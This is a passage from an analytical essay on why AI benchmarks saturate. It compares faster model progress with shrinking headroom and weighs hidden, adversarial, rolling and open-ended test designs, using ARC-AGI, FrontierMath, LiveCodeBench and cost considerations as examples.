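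By this estimate, MATH had about as much headroom as the recent tests, so it would have lasted longer mostly because models improved more slowly. But MATH was one of the longest-lived tests of its time, and the result might differ for a shorter-lived one. The estimate also assumes that a slope typical of models since 2023 applies to the systems of 2021.

The typical test of 2018 to 2021 lasted 30 months. How much of the shortening since then comes from faster progress depends on how fast models were improving in those years. At 6 points a year, the older tests would have had 15 points of headroom. Headroom would since have grown to 26 points, so faster progress would account for more than the whole shortening. At about 10 points a year, headroom would be unchanged, and faster progress would account for all of the shortening. At 14 points a year, the older tests would have had 35 points of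 headroom, and the shortening would come entirely from newer tests having less.

Some evidence suggests that the record ECI was already rising quickly before 2023. A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo has an ECI of 113, which is 13 points below GPT-4. If the original GPT-3.5 of 2022 was about as capable, the record rose by around 13 points in the year before GPT-4, nearly as fast as now. Epoch AI's 6-point trend excludes that jump because it starts just afterward.

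Over the whole of METR's record, however, the horizon grew only two thirds as fast as it has since 2023, so growth before 2023 must have been slower still. Together with the estimate for MATH and the larger starting gaps on newer tests, this makes faster model improvement the more likely cause of most of the shortening since 2018–2021. Smaller headroom probably contributed little, except on particular tests such as GLUE.

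### What counts as speed on this scale

The calculation separates speed from headroom, but its "faster models" category can include preparation for particular tests as well as gains in general ability. Epoch AI builds the index from benchmark scores, including those of all three tests in the table. If developers prepare their models for many tests at once, the index rises just as it would if the models had become more capable overall. Epoch AI acknowledges that such preparation can lead it to overestimate some models.

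The scale also assumes that a single number can describe a model. Ho and colleagues found exceptions much like Burnham's. On SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. The scale probably overstates the difficulty of the newest tests too, because few models do well on them and the curve is fitted mostly to scores near zero.

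A deeper objection is that a point may represent different amounts of progress at different places on the scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no existing measure of AI has units of constant size, as the Celsius scale does for temperature. Without such units, the split between speed and headroom is partly arbitrary. Suppose models take a year to go from 100 to 110 and later take six months to go from 140 to 150. Taken at face value, the speed of progress doubled. But the same dates also fit a constant speed if the ten later points represent only half as much real progress, in which case the second test had half the headroom.

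Stretching the difficulty scale would distort the S-curves for individual tests, which limits how far anyone can stretch it. But Ho and colleagues chose the S-curve for its simplicity, and a different curve would give somewhat different units. METR's horizons help because they measure difficulty in human time, though Fithian's results show that this unit is uneven too.

None of this covers the oldest tests. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* describes an index of 264 models and 59 benchmarks, with data from 2023 onwards. To place MNIST on the same scale, researchers would need systems that had taken both MNIST and later tests, but the early digit readers could only read digits. Current models that accept images could take MNIST, but if they all scored near the ceiling, researchers could learn little about its slope from their results. MNIST's record rose from 99.30% to 99.77% in 14 years, a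 change of 1.1 in the logit, compared with 4.4 for a rise from 10% to 90%. Without a slope, researchers can't convert that change into ECI points or compare the pace of those years with today's.

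## Whether private and refreshed tests last longer

If exposure to a benchmark's questions shortens its life, hiding or replacing those questions should lengthen it, but hiding them should help little if models saturate tests mainly because they are getting better at the tasks.

How much longer a test lasts when its questions are kept private depends on how fast models improve. If seeing the questions in training raises a model's score as much as four units of ability would, hiding them makes the test last four months longer when models gain one unit a month, but two months longer when they gain two.

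Replacing questions prevents contamination if the new ones are more recent than a model's training data. It prevents saturation only if they are also harder, because a stronger model will solve a fresh question of the same difficulty too. If models gain $g$ units a month and the questions get harder by $r$ units a month, a test with headroom $h$ lasts

$$L = \frac{h}{g - r}$$

A test with 24 units of headroom lasts 24 months if models gain one unit a month and its difficulty stays the same. It lasts 48 months if its difficulty instead rises by half a unit a month, and it never saturates if the questions get harder as fast as the models improve.

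### Hidden questions

The ARC-AGI series has the best-documented history of hidden questions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, publishes training puzzles so that developers can learn the format, but bases official scores on unpublished puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes two unpublished sets for ARC-AGI-2, with 120 puzzles each. The Foundation uses the semi-private set to test commercial models. Because these run on their developers' servers, it has to send the puzzles out, which carries some risk of a leak. It uses the fully private set only to test competition entries that run offline.

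The table gives the best scores on hidden puzzles. The 2020 and 2024 competition results come from *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on its newest test. The 93.0% score comes from *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the series.

| Test | Date of score | Hidden set | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 2020 | Private | About 20% |
| | 2024 | Private | 53.5% |
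| | 2026 | Semi-private | 93.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | November 2025 | Private | 24.0% |
| | February 2026 | Semi-private | 84.6% |
| | December 2026 | Private | 91.25% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | September 2026 | Semi-private | 62.7% or 99.9% |

Scores on the private sets are often lower because competition entries have little computing power. The 2025 winner spent about $0.20 per puzzle.

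ARC-AGI-1 lasted 61 months on R0bk's list, longer than almost any other test there. The main reason was probably the lack of reasoning models, not secrecy, much as progress on ImageNet depended on deep learning. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, even the newest language models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 if they answered without extended reasoning.

ARC-AGI-2 had the same format and protection, but it lasted at most 20 months. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the private set in this year's competition. The best score was 91.25%. With 120 puzzles, chance could produce a gap of about eight points between such scores, so the test can no longer reliably rank its best entrants. The winning score nearly quadrupled in a year, even though no competitor had seen the puzzles.

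ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with small games. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, and the score depends on how many actions a system needs compared with people. ARC Prize says the games "can't be memorized" because of the hidden set. Models scored under 1% at launch, and The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* later reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were still below 1%.

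Five months after ARC-AGI-3 launched, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard software, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its earlier reasoning between moves. By December, the best scores with the two kinds of software were 81.2% and 100%, according to Faisal. ARC-AGI-3 therefore saturated in about five months with the software that preserved reasoning, but had not saturated after eight months with the standard software.

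All three tests had hidden questions, yet the later ones saturated much sooner than the first, so hiding the questions doesn't guarantee that a test will last. But we can't tell from this series how long the tests would have lasted with public questions, because each version had a different difficulty and was used on different models.

Comparing scores on public and private puzzles from the same test is more direct. Icecuber, the program that won the 2020 competition, scored 39% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and about 20% on private ones. Its author could study the public puzzles while writing it, which may explain the gap, but the private puzzles may also have been harder.

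ARC-AGI-2 allows a better comparison because its makers tried to match the difficulty of its sets. In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) reports that his system solved 76.1% of the public evaluation puzzles and 72.9% of the semi-private ones. With about 120 puzzles in each set, chance could produce an 11-point gap, so a difference of about three points is no evidence that the public puzzles were easier for the system.

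If the difference is real, it equals only about three weeks of progress. On a test with ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21, it corresponds to 0.8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where recent progress has been 14 points a year. Allowing for chance, the benefit of seeing the public puzzles could be worth nearly four months. This is a rough estimate from one system, and the two runs differed in other ways. For example, the semi-private run cost $38.99 per puzzle, about twice as much as the public one.

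Akhtar and colleagues also found no difference in saturation between public and private tests, but the conference version of their study includes only four private ones.

### Why secrecy doesn't stop practice

Hiding questions prevents models from memorising them, but it doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how this could work for the earlier tests:

1. A model invents new puzzles in the ARC format.
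2. It tries to solve them.
3. A program checks the answers.
4. The developer trains the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers and repeats the process.

The loop can produce millions of puzzles, so many of the hidden puzzles will eventually closely resemble something in the training data, even if none has leaked.

Chollet and colleagues believe that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, perhaps by accident. Their evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in one piece of reasoning, correctly treated 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC puzzles store colours as numbers, but the model's instructions mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. This is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC material, though Chollet and colleagues say they can't measure how much that raised its score.

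One proposed remedy is to make the hidden questions deliberately different from the published examples. ARC Prize checked each ARC-AGI-3 game for novelty. If one program could solve two games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined, the games were probably too similar. This should make practice on the public games less useful, but a model will still do well if it is good at learning unfamiliar games, the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. ARC Prize reports that Astra worked out the rules of each game as compact logical statements and used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

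FrontierMath also relies on secrecy and was close to saturation after 19 months. It includes a holdout, a set of problems withheld even from a developer with access to the rest. If a model does much better on the accessible problems than on equally difficult holdout problems, the access probably helped. This comparison needs a large holdout, because a score of 50% on 50 problems has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way.

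### Questions written to defeat current models

Dynabench, the platform that Kiela and colleagues promoted with their chart of saturating benchmarks, replaced a fixed set of questions with repeated rounds of question writing. A person writes a question and immediately sees a model's answer. If the model is wrong, other people check that the question is fair and that its writer has the right answer. The questions that pass become test items and training data. The organisers then train a stronger model, and people try to write questions that it gets wrong.

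Adversarial NLI, an earlier dataset, used three such rounds. Its questions ask whether a passage supports a statement, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing scores about 33%. The writers tried to fool a BERT model in the first round and stronger models in the next two. In the 2020 comparison by Brown and colleagues, the best fine-tuned systems scored 73.8% on the first round, 50.7% on the second and 48.3% on the third. GPT-3 scored 40.2% on the third round.

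The later rounds were harder for models, so this design can make a test harder as well as refresh its questions. It also avoids SWAG's reliance on machine-written wrong answers. But Adversarial NLI stopped after three rounds and was a fixed test from then on.

There is little evidence on how long tests made this way last. In a 2023 post, Contextual AI called the Dynabench datasets "far from solved" but gave no scores, and the post's lead author had helped create Dynabench. Akhtar and colleagues cite Dynabench as a design that resists saturation, but this is a qualitative judgement rather than a result of their analysis.

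The method also depends on people being able to find models' mistakes. As models improve, each successful question takes more attempts. The number of attempts could be a useful score, since it can keep rising after ordinary accuracy has stopped being informative. But scores would be hard to compare between groups of writers, because some people are better at finding mistakes than others.

### New problems with dates

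Rolling tests continually draw new problems, often from programming and mathematics contests. LiveCodeBench uses programming problems with known publication dates. LiveBench covers more subjects, and *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) describes it as adding new problems every month.

The dates let an evaluator check for contamination by comparing a model's scores on problems from before and after its training cutoff. A drop may mean that the older problems were in the training data, or just that the newer ones are harder. To tell which, the evaluator also needs scores from a model whose training data couldn't have included either group. The table shows an invented example.

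| Model | Training data end | Problems from January–June 2026 | Problems from July–December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | December 2025 | 50% | 45% |
| B | June 2026 | 70% | 55% |
| C | December 2025 | 94% | 92% |

Model A had seen none of the problems, so its five-point drop suggests that the later problems are slightly harder. Model B drops by 15 points, and about ten of those probably come from having seen the earlier problems. Model C had seen none of the problems either, but it is much better and has nearly saturated the test.

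This comparison needs many problems in each period. With 200 per half-year, chance alone could create a ten-point difference between model A's drop and model B's, although the noise would be smaller if both models found the same problems hard.

Comparisons of old and new questions on other tests suggest that the effect of exposure varies widely. Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored about 16 points lower on MaxxBench's altered tasks than on the originals, while one network's error rate on MNIST rose by only a quarter of a point on new digits. A 16-point drop could delay saturation by about six months if scores rose by 30 points a year, as they did on Humanity's Last Exam.

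The rolling tests have had mixed results. Hudson measured the spread of scores among the ten best recent models on various programming tests. HumanEval and MBPP, two fixed tests of short problems, stopped separating the leading models early on, while versions of LiveCodeBench still separated them in 2026.

That isn't good evidence that new problems made LiveCodeBench last longer, because the test is also newer than HumanEval and its contest problems are harder. SWE-bench Verified and Aider, which have fixed problems, also still separated the leading models in the same analysis. Hudson's measure is also more lenient than a comparison under uniform conditions. It uses publicly reported scores, often from developers, and by this measure SWE-bench Verified was still informative after uniform runs could no longer reliably separate the top five models.

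LiveCodeBench has little room left for higher scores. Akhtar and colleagues' gap and saturation index for it imply that the best model scored about 92% and the fifth-best about 88%. The top five models on LiveBench were already too close to tell apart, at about 79%. The best score on MathArena, which like LiveCodeBench uses new contest problems, had reached 97%.

One would expect these scores if new problems protect against contamination but not saturation. Contest organisers set the difficulty for human competitors, who improve much more slowly than AI models, so $r$ in the formula at the start of this section is close to zero.

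### Tasks with a higher limit or none

Another design lets a benchmark's makers raise the difficulty without inventing a new kind of test. In MirrorCode, models recreate existing programs without seeing the code, and the makers can make the task harder by choosing larger programs. The smallest programs have tens or hundreds of lines, and the largest in early versions had about 100,000. On Epoch AI's podcast in May 2026, Tom Adamczewski said the format could in principle extend to projects with tens of millions of lines, such as the Linux kernel.

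The benchmark is still new, and the best model scored 56% in June. Adamczewski guessed that models given more computing power could already recreate every program up to about 100,000 lines long. If so, the published version may saturate soon, and the benchmark will last only if its makers keep adding larger programs.

PostTrainBench scores can keep rising after they reach the human level. In this benchmark, AI agents further train a pretrained language model, and the score reflects how well the resulting model performs. The human reference score is 51.1%, and Epoch AI argues that there is no reason for progress to stop there. Because the score is a percentage, it has a maximum, but one far above the human reference. Measures such as how much faster a program runs have no fixed maximum, although the possible improvement may still be limited.

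FrontierMath: Open Problems uses mathematics problems that people have tried and failed to solve. Each contributor writes a program that can check a proposed solution. Nobody needs to know the answer in advance, so there is no answer to leak at release.

Once someone publishes a solution, however, later models may learn it. A problem can show that the first model to solve it did something new, but it may be useless for comparing that model with its successors. Open problems also aren't necessarily beyond current AI. Faisal mentions a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude. A small set of open problems could go unsolved for years or be solved within months, and the benchmark's makers can't easily tell which, because they don't know how hard the problems are.

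### Comparing scores and checking answers

Changing a test's questions makes it harder to compare scores over time. Suppose one model scores 60% on this year's version and another scores 70% on next year's. The second model may be better, or the new version may be easier. If the two versions share 100 questions and both models get half of those right, the models are probably about equally good and the new version is easier.

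But the shared questions are also the oldest and most exposed, so a newer model that has learned some of them will look better than it is. Testing old models on the new questions avoids this problem, but it costs money and is impossible once a developer withdraws a model. A common scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index can link versions if enough models have been tested on both.

For open-ended tests, reporting an absolute result can help keep scores comparable when tasks are added. For example, adding ten huge programs to MirrorCode would lower every model's average, but the size of the largest program a model can recreate would change only if the model recreated one of the new ones.

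Private tests are also a problem because outsiders can't check them. Teams were able to find wrong answers in MNIST, ImageNet and GSM8K because the questions were public. FrontierMath's users had to rely on Epoch AI to discover that 42% of the original problems contained errors. Independent tests on hidden questions are still useful for checking developers' claims. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI*, many widely cited ARC scores above 80% came from fewer than ten puzzles.

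Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the questions secret but publishing the procedures for writing, checking and scoring them, with independent oversight. Outsiders could then judge the process without being able to train models on the questions, but they would still have to trust whoever checked the answers.

### Money and development time

Harder questions tend to cost more because fewer people can write them. Esposito and Zhang use $C(\theta)$ for the minimum cost of a question with difficulty $\theta$. A useful question has to be about as difficult as the best models can handle, so it costs roughly $C(c)$, where $c$ is the models' ability. If cost rises faster as difficulty increases, each equal gain in ability raises the cost of a new question by more than the previous gain did.

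That conclusion follows directly from the assumption about costs. As evidence, Esposito and Zhang use data from micro1, a platform for expert labour, on more than a thousand professionals to show that scarce expert judgement earns a premium. This supports the idea that hard questions are expensive, but it doesn't show how the cost will grow as models improve.

They also argue that companies will spend too little on good tests. If a benchmark is worth $10 million to its users but its maker can earn only a tenth of that, the maker has no commercial reason to spend more than $1 million.

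The Epoch AI team is more optimistic. On the podcast, Adamczewski accepted that tests of more impressive abilities will cost more, but argued that their results will also be worth more as AI becomes more powerful. If every other test were saturated, a team with the only unsaturated one would have something extremely valuable. Greg Burnham suggested judging the cost of benchmarks as a share of AI companies' revenue.

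The podcast's host, Anson Ho, raised the harder objection that a test that takes six months to build may be saturated by the time it is ready, however much its makers spend. At 14 index points a year, models gain seven points in six months. By the interval formula, that gain would raise the starting score on a test with a slope of 0.22 from a planned 10% to about 34% by release. If the test took three months to build, the starting score would be about 19%.

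Adamczewski guessed that AI tools roughly double the speed of his own work on benchmarks, though he said he was very uncertain. More staff could also help, because people can write different questions at the same time. Burnham recommended releasing a small sample of difficult tasks first and abandoning the project if models solve them easily. He added that even a test saturated at release provides useful information about what AI can do.

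Coming up with good ideas may be harder to speed up. Burnham said that the main difficulty with Open Problems was finding suitable problems, which AI wasn't very good at. The ARC-AGI-3 team set up a game studio, had each developer work on three or four games at once and automated much of the testing, but found that thinking of new games was often harder than building them.

ARC-AGI-3 is also the clearest case in which a test may have taken longer to develop than it lasted. Chollet and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that they had focused on it for the previous six months, so it had been in development for at least eight months by release. Five months after release, Astra nearly reached the maximum score with software that preserves a model's reasoning. The standard version is still useful, and major tests such as GPQA Diamond lasted much longer than six months. The problem Ho raised is therefore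 a serious risk for some tests, but not yet a general rule.

Running these tests can be expensive too. The run in which Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000, and the run with the higher score cost about $19,000. Regularly testing many models on new versions would multiply these costs.

### Which designs have a measured effect

The best evidence that some tests last longer is still the finding by Akhtar and colleagues that expert-written tests are less saturated, though this may just reflect greater difficulty. Existing comparisons show no clear benefit from keeping tests secret, but they are too small to rule out an extension of a few months, and they don't isolate the effect of practice on similar questions.

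The other designs are based on sound reasoning but have no measured effect on how long a test lasts. Repeated adversarial rounds made Adversarial NLI's questions harder, which should help as long as the rounds continue. Rolling tests can expose contamination, but the leading ones are either nearly saturated or no longer separate the best models. The argument for open-ended tests is the strongest because they can leave much more room for improvement, but they are too new to have a track record.

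Researchers could measure the effect of secrecy by writing a large set of questions, dividing it at random, and publishing only one half. They would test the same models on both halves, which would start out equally difficult. If the public half saturated earlier, the difference would show how much exposure to the questions had shortened its useful life.
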